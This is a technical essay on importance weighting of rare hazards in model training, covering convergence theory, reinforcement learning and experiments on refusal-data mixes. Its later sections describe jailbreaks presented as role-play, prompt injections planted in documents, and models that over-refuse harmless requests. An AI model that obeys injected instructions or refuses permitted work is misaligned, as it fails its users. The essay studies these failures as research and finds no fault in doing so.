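Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general version. If a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent with any positive weights approaches the same boundary, the one with the largest margin (the greatest distance to the nearest examples). The weights affect only how fast it gets there. The bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring t, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. If the model can't separate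 part of the data, the weights determine the solution on that part however long training runs. For neural networks that separate their training data, Xu and colleagues show that the size of the margin does not depend on the weights in the limit of very weak regularisation.

These results rely on losses like the exponential, which never reach zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, obtain a similar result for squared error with a different argument. Each step of gradient descent on a linear model adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable this way fits every example exactly. The importance weights therefore change the path to this solution but not the solution. In a demonstration with six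 images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, weighted and unweighted training converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to very wide neural networks and to importance weights that change during training, provided that every weight settles at a value above zero.

This explains how the effect of the weights can fade even under target shift, where a more flexible model was not expected to help. The permanent bias applies to the function that training approaches as the amount of data grows without limit. With a finite training set, a large network can fit even the ambiguous examples, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift between examples. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping the labels of 5% of the images in each class. The network could still fit all the labels, including the false ones, and the weights again had little effect.

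For an agent trained this way, a wrong weight may do no harm, but a correct weight won't offset the oversampling of hazards. Removing examples has a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other, and weights did not reverse this. In the running example, the developers could match the true frequency by keeping only eight of the 2,000 hazards alongside the 8,000 ordinary tasks. The effect of this correction would probably last, as would the effect of any error in it. If they estimated the frequency at 0.01, they would keep 81 hazards, and at 0.0001 they would keep one at most. They would also lose most of the experience that oversampling was meant to provide.

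### Short runs and strong penalties

Many training runs end long before the weights have faded. To see how much this can matter, give the agent a separate level of caution for marked folders, starting at 0, with 1 as the right level. Let h be the hazard's share of the weighted mix and let the loss on marked folders be ½ · h · (1 − c)². With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − h. After t steps,

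c = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ.

An L2 penalty of ½ · λ · c² has a similar effect even if training runs to the end, because the penalized loss is lowest at h / (h + λ). The table shows the level of caution as a percentage of the right level, with λ = 0.001 in the last column.

| Weights based on | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Fully trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 9% |
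| True frequency, 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Estimate of 0.01 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Unweighted training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

Developers who compared the agents after 100,000 steps would conclude that the weights make no difference. If they then cut training to 1,000 steps to save money, the agent with the tenfold underestimate would have learned a tenth of the necessary caution. Adding the penalty would do about the same damage. Even with the correct weight, the agent would fall well short of the necessary caution in both cases, because a correctly weighted rare stratum is slow to learn.

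The strength of the penalty matters too. Zhai and colleagues prove for squared error that regularisation changes the final model substantially only if it clearly worsens the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton had already asked whether there is a principled way to choose the penalty if the weights work only with one. A developer who knows the right weight still doesn't know which L2 coefficient will give it the right influence, and tuning the coefficient for some other purpose changes that influence.

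The BERT result suggests that importance weights, and any errors in them, still affect a language model after a few epochs of fine-tuning. But BERT is small by current standards and the task had only two possible answers, so the 100 epochs are weak evidence of how long the effect would last in a current model that writes text or carries out tasks.

More recent work on language models treats weights as an active influence on training but does not measure whether the effect of an incorrect frequency weight fades. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for choosing and weighting training data, cites a method that gives higher-loss examples more weight and reports faster convergence and better performance. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) derives the weights that would most reduce the loss on a target task at the next fine-tuning step. These weights depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients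 into parameter changes, and shift as training proceeds. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated weights may destabilise training or favour narrow signals over general ability. These findings give developers little reason to assume that a weight that was harmless in one training recipe will be harmless in another.

### When the policy produces the data

The evidence for reinforcement learning is less clear. Byrd and Lipton tested only classification, though they say their findings have practical consequences for off-policy reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from actions that a different policy chose. They also mention an imitation-learning algorithm that worked without the importance weights it should need in theory. That is a hint that weights can be unnecessary outside classification, but it doesn't show what a wrong weight would do.

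The explanations above assume a fixed set of examples with known answers, which the network can eventually fit. An agent that learns by acting keeps changing its own training data. If too much weight on hazards teaches it to stop at every unfamiliar folder, it gets no more experience of continuing, and the early error may persist even if the weight's direct effect would have faded. Fresh episodes also make memorisation harder. The agent keeps meeting new folders that look the same, and clearing some turns out well while clearing others destroys data. This resembles the overlapping case, where the weights matter permanently, so there is some reason to expect their effect to fade less than in the image experiments.

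Developers can check this for their own training recipe by training two agents whose hazard weights differ by a factor of ten and comparing how often each one stops. They would need to repeat the comparison after any substantial change to the training length, optimiser or regularisation.

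## Weight errors in reinforcement learning over many steps

A coding agent may need 200 steps to finish a task. A hazard can arise at any step, and each action affects which situations come next. Developers can weight each step separately or give the whole episode (one run of the task) a single weight. With either method, a wrong hazard frequency makes the agent train for the wrong world, but the methods differ in how much the error can grow as tasks get longer.

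### One ratio per update

In edge computing, a phone or a car sends heavy computation to a small server nearby, for example at a mobile base station. As the user moves, the network operator moves the service from server to server. Servers occasionally fail, and the user's job fails too unless a backup is running elsewhere. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent to place both the service and the backup. The agent has to choose while it is still uncertain whether the server will fail, so a wrong weight can change the best decision.

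The agent learns in a simulator by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after action a in state s, with costs as negative rewards. Let p be the true probability of a failure at each step. One update works as follows:

1. The simulator makes the server fail with a higher probability q, set to the share of the state's estimated value that comes from failures. Costlier failures therefore occur more often in training.
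2. The algorithm computes a weight w, which is p/q after a failure and (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise.
3. It computes a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, b), from the reward r and the best estimate in the next state s′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
4. It moves the old estimate towards the weighted target, with learning rate α:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [w · (r + γ · max Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)].

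As before, the sampling rate cancels on average, even though it now changes during training. Siew and colleagues use this to prove that the estimates converge to the optimal values for a system with failure rate p if the learning rate declines suitably.

The proof does not require p to be the real failure rate. If the weights use p-hat instead, a failure has an effective probability of q · (p-hat/q) = p-hat, and the remaining steps are unchanged. The algorithm then converges to the best policy for a system whose servers fail at rate p-hat, and further training only brings it closer to that policy.

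In one of the experiments, a failure without a backup costs 4,000 and the failure rate is 0.01, so going without a backup costs 40 per step on average. A backup that cost 10 per step would be worth having, but an operator who put a rate of 0.001 into the weights would expect to lose only 4 per step without it. The trained agent would then go without the backup, saving 10 per step but losing an average of 40 to failures.

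Because FIRE multiplies only the target by the weight, it is also sensitive to an error that was harmless in the one-step case. Multiplying all the weights by a constant c left the optimum unchanged there, but here it also multiplies the discount factor by c. With γ = 0.99, weights that are 1% too large give an effective discount factor of 0.9999, and the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead instead of 100. With weights 2% too large, the factor exceeds 1 and the estimates can grow without limit. Developers could cause this kind of error by adjusting only the hazard's weight. At a failure rate of 0.01, doubling the weight for failures and leaving the other unchanged raises the average weight to 1.01. Computing the weights from a single p-hat avoids the problem because they then always average 1. Multiplying the whole bracket by w also avoids it, because a constant then changes only the learning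 rate.

Siew and colleagues' agents had lower average costs and much lower costs during failures than Q-learning agents that encountered failures at the natural rate of 0.01, but they spent more on backups. This supports oversampling, but no experiment varies the assumed failure rate, since the weights and the test both use 0.01. One baseline trained without any failures, which resembles assuming a rate of zero, but it also could not place backups, so its worse results cannot be attributed to a wrong rate alone.

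FIRE makes two simplifications that would matter for other agents. One version of the algorithm, meant for large networks, uses the same failure rate in every state because separate rates may be impractical to specify. If half the servers failed at a rate of 0.002 and half at 0.018, a single rate of 0.01 would be correct on average, but eta would be 5 for the more reliable servers and 0.56 for the others. FIRE also assumes that failures don't depend on the agent's actions. A coding agent that works on a temporary copy of a project will encounter fewer irreplaceable files than one that works on the original, so its hazard frequency depends partly on its policy.

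### Averaging over rare conditions

An algorithm can also take rare conditions into account without weighting its training examples. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, use a method called ALOQ to optimise a robot's policy over a distribution of conditions that the robot can't observe but a simulator can set, such as the distance to a wall. ALOQ fits a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of policy and condition, and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round it picks a promising policy, then simulates the condition that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return. Rare, severe conditions can therefore come up often in simulation while the average still counts them at their assumed frequency. If that frequency is wrong, ALOQ optimises for the wrong mix of conditions,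 as weighted training does.

In one experiment, a six-legged robot had to walk despite possible damage. Paul and colleagues assumed that each of four legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, so the robot was undamaged only 52% of the time. ALOQ's policy had a higher expected reward than the best policy for an undamaged robot. With much lower damage rates, the policy for an undamaged robot could have the higher expected reward.

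When the distribution isn't known beforehand, they estimate it. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with unknown joint friction, where too much torque could break a joint. They ran a baseline policy, used the observed returns to work out which friction values were plausible, and optimised the average result over 50 draws from this set. In 1,000 test cases, the resulting policy had an average cost of 19.8 and severe outcomes in 0.2% of cases. A policy optimised for the single most probable friction value had an average cost of 28.8 and severe outcomes in 4.2%. But the test cases came from a finer sample of the same estimated distribution, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the estimate is wrong.

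Averaging helps less when the unknown quantity is the hazard frequency. In the running example, a policy's average loss is linear in p, so averaging over several plausible values of p is the same as using their mean. Developers who considered 0.0001 and 0.01 equally likely would train for about 0.005, five times the true frequency. Averaging helped with the arm because the loss rises abruptly when a joint breaks, so the loss at a typical friction value is a poor estimate of the average loss.

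### Errors that add and errors that multiply

Suppose the hazard in the running example arises with probability 0.001 at every step instead of once per 1,000 tasks. A task of 200 steps then contains 0.2 hazards on average. If each causes a loss of 500, the expected loss is 100 per task. An agent trained with a tenfold overestimate acts as if the expected loss were 1,000. It would mistakenly make a full backup before starting even if the delay caused a loss of 300. Over more steps, both the true and the overestimated loss grow, but the overestimate remains ten times the true loss. The same holds for FIRE's basic algorithm, which uses one ratio per update.

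Other methods learn from the outcome of whole episodes. If the probabilities in training and use differ at every step, the correct weight for an episode is the product of all its per-step ratios, so errors in these ratios multiply. An error of 1% in the same direction at each of 200 steps makes the episode's weight wrong by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, and an error of 5% makes it wrong by a factor of about 17,000. Errors in random directions largely cancel, so the weight would typically be off by about 15% for errors of 1% and by a factor of two for errors of 5%.

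A wrong hazard rate produces systematic errors. With a true failure rate of 0.01 per step, an episode of 200 steps contains two failures on average. If the weights are calculated with a rate of 0.1 instead, each failure makes the episode's weight ten times too large, and each of the 198 uneventful steps multiplies it by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. The weight of this typical episode is then less than a millionth of its correct value. Training would depend almost entirely on episodes with around 20 failures, which almost never occur in reality.

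Using a single weight per episode avoids the compounding. If the starting conditions determine whether a task is hazardous, a tenfold overestimate gives an eta of 10 whether the task has five steps or 200. Paul and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, OFFER, lets the changed conditions affect only the start of the episode because the ratio estimates are otherwise unstable. A faster variant of FIRE passes rewards back to earlier steps and multiplies ratios along the way. Siew and colleagues prove only that this variant's estimates stay bounded, and only for one setting.

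### Two engines, two probabilities

In current practice, wrong ratios are best documented in reinforcement learning for language models. These ratios compare the probability that the training software assigns to a token (a word or part of a word) in the model's output with the sampling software's probability of producing it. They don't depend on how often hazards occur, so developers could know p exactly and still have wrong ratios.

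The two probabilities differ because developers use a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, to write the responses and a separate training engine to compute the gradients. Even when both engines hold the same parameters, they carry out the calculations differently. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms, and this order can change with the number of responses processed at once. Some developers widen the gap by running the inference engine at lower numerical precision. Others let it keep writing responses with old parameters while the training engine updates its own.

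The correct ratio for each token is the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Training without a correction treats it as 1. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tracks the difference between the two log-probabilities while training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The average difference was small, but the largest in some batches was close to 1, a ratio of about 2.7 or its inverse. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a log-probability error of about 0.02 per token, or 2%, with an 8-bit sampler. Over long responses this added up to 8.9, which changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 7,300. With a 16-bit sampler, the numerical error was below 0.001 per token.

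These errors can build up more in longer responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove that the error in an uncorrected gradient is at most a constant times T², where T is the length of the response. The gap between the two engines' distributions over text grows in proportion to the number of tokens so far, and summing its effects over T positions gives the square. In their training runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. That raises the bound by a factor of 9 to 16, though the actual error may have grown less.

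### The link to training collapse

To test whether the mismatch causes training to fail, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. A model with 30 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems with either VeXact or vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. Since only the inference engine differed, this is strong evidence that small numerical errors can cause a collapse. Smaller models showed the same pattern, including in repeats with other random seeds, but all these tests used mathematics problems.

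The failures occur partly because the trainer improves its own version of the policy, which differs slightly from the version the sampler runs. In the first ten steps of one test with vLLM, 17.3% of the measured token probabilities fell when the update should have raised them or rose when it should have lowered them, compared with none with VeXact.

Standard monitoring may not catch the problem early. In a run where the trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself, two common measures of how far the policy had moved stayed close to their VeXact values for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Both measures used the trainer's probabilities on each side of the comparison, so they did not include the gap between the engines.

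### Better ratios or smaller steps

Researchers disagree about how to fix the problem. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* finds that capping the token ratios and discarding responses with too much accumulated mismatch comes close to the results of VeXact, the exact engine it uses as a reference.

Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical of ratio corrections. Without corrections, their training of a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 300. Capping the token ratios prevented the collapse, but most of the other corrections they tried only delayed it. Switching to a more precise 16-bit number format did not help. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, so they argue that the mismatch is a problem of optimisation and not just of rounding. They propose halving the learning rate at regular intervals,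 each about 1.8 times the number of steps before response length surges. The factor comes from two models, so it may not apply to others.

These findings are compatible, since the mismatch may cause the initial error and the learning rate may determine whether that error grows. Neither study settles this, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare their runs with an exact engine, and the VeXact experiments did not include a lower learning rate.

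Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why corrections succeed in some cases and fail in others. They separate the numerical error between the engines from the lag that arises when the sampler uses old parameters. In their runs, the numerical error stayed roughly constant. The lag fed on itself, because it biased the next update, which moved the trainer further from the sampler. They trained a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps, with the following accuracy at the end:

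| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratios and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the average update direction under the sampler, so a reward that is the same for every possible next token causes no change. An up-to-date 16-bit sampler gave 46.5%. Corrections made up for most or all of the numerical error but only part of the lag. On a larger model, ratio correction stopped working at step 11, when the ratios had become so uneven that the batch was worth less than half its size in equally weighted examples. When this happens, Li and colleagues recommend copying the current parameters to the sampler.

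This account fits the benefit of a lower learning rate, since in their runs the lag depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. But it doesn't fully explain the collapses that Zhang and colleagues saw. The mismatch grew even though their sampler had no deliberate lag. They suspect that training moved the parameters into a region where the same rounding errors have larger effects. Forty steps would probably be too few to reveal that.

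### Consequences for hazard weights

Developers can measure errors in token ratios by computing the same probability with both engines, or remove them with an engine like VeXact. They have no reference value for how often a hazard occurs, so they can only collect more evidence about the world.

A lower learning rate is also unlikely to help with a wrong hazard weight. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues split the expected result of a training step into progress, the effect of bias and a penalty for noise. If the learning rate is small, halving it roughly halves the progress and the effect of bias, while the noise penalty falls to a quarter. A wrong hazard weight is a bias, so smaller steps lead more slowly to the same wrong policy.

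If an agent's actions affect how often it meets hazards, a frequency measured at the start of training becomes outdated as the agent learns. For example, an agent that learned to work on temporary copies might halve its rate of dangerous situations, and weights that were correct at the start would then give hazards an eta of 2. Developers can limit this error by remeasuring the frequency with the current agent at intervals during training, but they must collect new logs each time.

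## Measured effects of too much or too little weight on hazards

The experiments in this section change the share of dangerous cases in the training data and measure how the model behaves. The researchers did this deliberately, to study or improve a model, not because they had misjudged how often hazards occur. A weight has the same effect on training whatever the reason for it, so the results are also relevant to weights that are wrong by mistake.

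The models are language models that should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request, called over-refusal, corresponds to a needless stop in the running example, and answering a harmful request corresponds to a missed hazard. If the threshold model from that example applies here, putting more weight on harmful requests should make the models refuse more harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones.

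### Changing the share of refusals

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a case close to an accidental weight error. While training a small Brazilian Portuguese model, they expanded their set of example refusals to 1,539 but kept only 200 examples of general instructions. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, with the model refusing 17 of the 34 harmless requests in the test.

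They then trained six models on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, varying the share of general data in the mix from 10% to 60%. Over that range, the odds that a training example was a refusal fell by a factor of about six. Over-refusal dropped from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%.

The rise at the end is only two requests, from two refusals out of 34 at 50% to four at 60%, and Menezes and colleagues say they cannot tell from their sample whether it is real. The earlier fall, from 11 refusals to two, is much harder to attribute to chance. The models refused all 16 harmful test requests when general data made up 30% of the mix or less, and failed to refuse one or two when it made up more. Each mix had only one training run, and the last mix had more than twice as many examples as the first because the researchers added general data without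 removing anything.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used a much larger test, with 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. They trained five models on mixes of helpful answers and refusals. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order.

| Model | Before training | 20% refusals in the mix | 5% refusals in the mix |
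|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 8.6 / 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

Reducing the share of refusal examples from 20% to 5% divides the odds of a refusal example by almost five. In all five models, this reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 5 to 10 percentage points and refusals of harmful prompts by 2 to 8 points. The threshold model predicts a decrease in both.

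When Zbib and colleagues trained models on refusals alone, three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps of 32 examples each, and the two Qwen models reached that level within 30 steps. One would expect this result when the ordinary stratum has a weight of zero.

The table is not a precise measurement of the effect of the weight, because Zbib and colleagues did not fully equalise the amount of training across the mixes. They warn against a causal interpretation. The amount of training can change the refusal rate by more than the difference between the mixes in the table. On a mix with 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at an early checkpoint and 19.5% at a later one.

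Second, another language model decided which responses counted as refusals. In a balanced sample, it labeled 16.7% of responses to harmless prompts and 82.0% of responses to harmful ones as refusals, whereas human reviewers labeled 23.3% and 76.7%. These errors are about as large as many of the differences between mixes. Part of the error should cancel in comparisons between mixes, because the same model judged all of them.

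### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A weight that is too high does the most damage where harmless and harmful cases look alike. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, for instance by presenting a harmful request as role-play. They sampled 64 responses to each jailbreak and kept the jailbreaks that worked in some of those responses but not all. They then trained the model to give one of its own safe responses to each prompt in either the half that had worked most often or a random half.

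In a second set of runs, they alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of look-alikes, harmless prompts written in the same style. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| Added training data | Jailbreaks that succeed | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
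| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model safer but also made it refuse about four in five harmless look-alikes. Adding look-alikes to the training data removed much of this over-refusal and reversed a smaller part of the safety gain. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with more over-refusal. It refused 90% of look-alikes after training on the hardest jailbreaks alone and 66% when the training data included look-alikes.

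The mixed runs used twice as many training prompts, so Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of plain harmless prompts. It refused 30.5% of look-alikes, more than the original model, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, they did not mix jailbreaks with plain harmless prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the look-alikes' resemblance to jailbreaks and how much came from halving the jailbreaks' share of the training prompts.

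In theory, the resemblance should help because look-alikes lower the odds of danger that the model learns mainly for prompts that resemble jailbreaks, where most needless refusals occur. A larger weight on all harmless prompts would divide those odds by the same factor everywhere. Look-alikes also change the make-up of the ordinary stratum, so a single number such as kappa no longer describes the whole error. If look-alikes are far more common in training than in use, the model could comply with too many real jailbreaks.

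The choice of hazards also matters. Jailbreaks made up half of each mixed run in the table, but the refusal rate on look-alikes was 19 percentage points higher in the run with the hardest jailbreaks. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the hazard's share of the mix alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that the share of hazards in a training set matters more than their number. They built a training set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts and half harmless prompts designed to provoke a refusal. They compared it with 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, the safety-only set that their harmful prompts came from. The table shows averages over several tests.

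| Model and training set | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, half harmless | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1, safety only, 2,400 examples | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1, safety only, 19,000 examples | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, half harmless | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, safety only, 2,400 examples | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, safety only, 19,000 examples | 2.8% | 40.4% |

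Replacing half of the safety data with harmless prompts roughly halved over-refusal and roughly doubled the rate of unsafe responses. Using about eight times as much safety-only data changed over-refusal much less, lowering it slightly in one model and raising it in the other. But Li and colleagues chose their harmful prompts to cover many kinds of risk, so the comparison with a random sample does not isolate the effect of the share of harmless prompts.

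### Agents that read other people's instructions

An agent that reads emails or technical documentation often encounters instructions that its user did not write. Some, such as a note on how to format a reply, help with the task. Others are prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in a document to divert the agent. An agent trained mainly on prompt injections might learn to ignore useful instructions too.

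Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, trained Qwen3-4B to recognise instructions in a document, classify them and act accordingly. They compared four kinds of training data:

| Training data | Harmful instructions rejected | Useful instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Harmful instructions only | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| Useful instructions only | 65.8% | 94.6% |
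| Both kinds, in separate documents | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Both kinds, including some documents with both | 91.2% | 89.5% |

In Shi and colleagues' results, training on harmful instructions alone slightly increased how often the model followed useful ones, from 72.5% in the untrained model to 74.8%, although they write that it destroys the model's willingness to do so. Other training mixes raised this rate to between 84% and 95%, so leaving out useful instructions meant missing a larger improvement. Performance on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a test for tool-using agents, fell slightly, from 42.1% to 40.2%.

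In the last two rows, combining the two kinds of instruction in the same document improved both rates, whereas shifting weight alone should improve one at the expense of the other. A plausible explanation is that the model could no longer judge a document as a whole, so it had to learn to tell the two kinds apart. In the running example, this corresponds to a clearer warning signal.

Shi and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each useful instruction it followed and a penalty for each harmful one. A coefficient sets the size of the penalty, so it acts as a weight on the hazard. The researchers removed each part of the reward in turn, but did not report a sweep of the coefficient. Removing the reward for useful instructions biased the model towards refusing, and removing the penalty biased it towards complying, as expected when one stratum's weight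 is set to zero.

Even the full method caused some over-refusal. On harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections, the model's accuracy fell from 93.2% before training to 88.8% after. With three such words in a prompt, accuracy was 84.1%.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

So far, more weight on hazards has meant fewer missed hazards, but this depends on the training examples showing the right behaviour. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on tasks such as mathematics and translation. Such training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so they added one safety example for every 100 task examples.

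The effect depended heavily on where the safety examples came from. When Llama-3-8B was trained on the tasks alone, harmful requests succeeded 20.2% of the time, averaged over seven tasks. Adding random examples from the Aegis safety data set lowered the rate to 7.5%, while adding random examples from BeaverTails, another safety data set, raised it to 59.2%. For a set of school mathematics problems, the added 1% was about 72 examples, and taking them from BeaverTails raised the rate from 31% to 68%.

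Some answers in BeaverTails comply with harmful requests. One, for example, starts to suggest how to slip an insect into someone's food. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples like this for the result. They avoided most of the damage by choosing examples in which the recommended answer was closer to a refusal than the model's own answer was. With BeaverTails examples chosen this way, the success rate was 13.7%.

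Suppose a model already refuses nine out of ten harmful requests, but only six out of ten examples added for safety show a refusal. Training the model to imitate these examples will make it less safe, and the more weight they have, the closer its refusal rate will get to six in ten. The correct weight is calculated on the assumption that the loss rewards the right action, so it does not account for this. A developer could estimate the hazard's frequency perfectly and still make the agent more dangerous by giving the safety examples the correct weight.

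Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while training on the mathematics problems. With BeaverTails, a larger share made the models less safe. With Aegis, a small amount made harmful requests succeed much less often, but adding more sometimes raised their success rate again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the limited range of risks in the examples, but the sweep does not test this. In general, the safer models in these experiments also refused more harmless requests.

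### What carries over to other models

Large changes in the share of hazards had fairly predictable effects when the examples were sound. In the refusal experiments, models trained with many more dangerous cases missed fewer hazards and refused more harmless requests. The effects of small changes were less predictable. ALLaM refused 24.3% of harmless prompts when refusals made up 10% of the mix and 24.1% when they made up 15%, a difference that could easily be noise.

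The best share of refusals differed between models. Zbib and colleagues looked for the setting with the least over-refusal among those where the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. For four of the five models, this was a mix with 5% refusals. Fanar needed 20%, and it reached the 90% target in only two of three runs. In the best settings for the Brazilian model, refusals made up between 42% and 51% of the mix. A developer who copied the share from another project could therefore give refusals far too much or too little weight.

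Such experiments also cannot identify the right weight by themselves, because it depends on how often hazards occur in use. In their selected settings with 5% refusals, three of the Arabic-capable models (Llama-3-8B and the two Qwen models) refused just under 93% of harmful prompts. In their selected settings with 10% refusals, they refused just over 95%, but over-refusal rose by 8 to 9 percentage points.

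This change causes about 30 needless refusals for each additional harmful request refused if one request in ten is harmful, and between 3,200 and 3,700 if one in 1,000 is. If a missed hazard is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the running example, the change would be worthwhile at the first rate but not at the second. The benefit is probably smaller than calculated here, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Reviewers examined 44 such responses to harmful prompts and judged 25 of them harmful.

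Over-refusal is a useful sign of too much weight on hazards, but it can have other causes. Fanar refused 28.8% of harmless prompts before Zbib and colleagues trained it, and training on mixes that included refusals reduced this figure. The rate also depends on the test. The Llama model that Gupta and colleagues trained on the hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes refused 49.0% of look-alikes but only 14.3% of plain harmless prompts. To find out whether the weight is responsible, developers need to compare models that differ only in the weight, using requests that resemble those in deployment.

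Extra weight on hazards can sometimes also improve behaviour in ordinary situations. Before training reaches the best policy, both strata may push the model's parameters in the same direction, although they push in opposite directions at the best policy itself. For example, an agent that learns to recognise who wrote an instruction can use this skill both to reject a prompt injection and to follow a useful note.

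This may be why Qwen3-4B followed slightly more useful instructions after training only on harmful ones. However, the training also taught it a new way of reasoning about documents, which could have helped by itself. Such gains can occur even when the hazard's weight is too high. Once the model has learned what the two strata have in common, the same weight may start to make ordinary behaviour worse, so early improvement in both strata is weak evidence that the weight is correct.

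## When weighted training does worse than unweighted training

Developers can train on the mix without weights. This assumes that hazards are as common in deployment as in the mix, which is usually false, but it makes the fullest use of the data because every example counts equally. Weighting gives up some precision to match deployment better. If the estimate of how common hazards are in deployment is bad enough, or the data is scarce enough, the weighted agent does worse than an unweighted one.

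### A break-even rule

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a small regression model in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024). The population has two groups, and the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both, except that one group's outcomes are higher by a constant. The intercept is a_1 in the first group and a_0 in the second. The model can't see the group, so it has to use one intercept for everyone, like the agent with a single level of caution for all folders.

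Let the first group be the hazard stratum, with true frequency p and training share q, and let the weights assume a frequency of p-hat. The model has d features and learns from n examples whose noise has variance σ². For large n, its expected squared error in deployment is roughly σ² plus a bias term and a variance term:

bias = [p · (1 − p-hat)² + (1 − p) · p-hat²] · (a_1 − a_0)²

variance = σ² · [p-hat² / q + (1 − p-hat)² / (1 − q)] · (d + 1) / n.

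The bias is smallest when p-hat equals p. The variance is smallest when p-hat equals q, which makes all the weights equal to 1. Their sum is smallest at

p-hat = (p + eta_n · q) / (1 + eta_n),

where eta_n = σ² · (d + 1) / (n · (a_1 − a_0)² · q · (1 − q)).

This eta_n, which is unrelated to the weight error eta, measures the noise relative to the difference between the groups and falls in proportion to 1/n. The best weights therefore correspond to a frequency between the training share and the true one, and this frequency moves towards the true one as the data grows.

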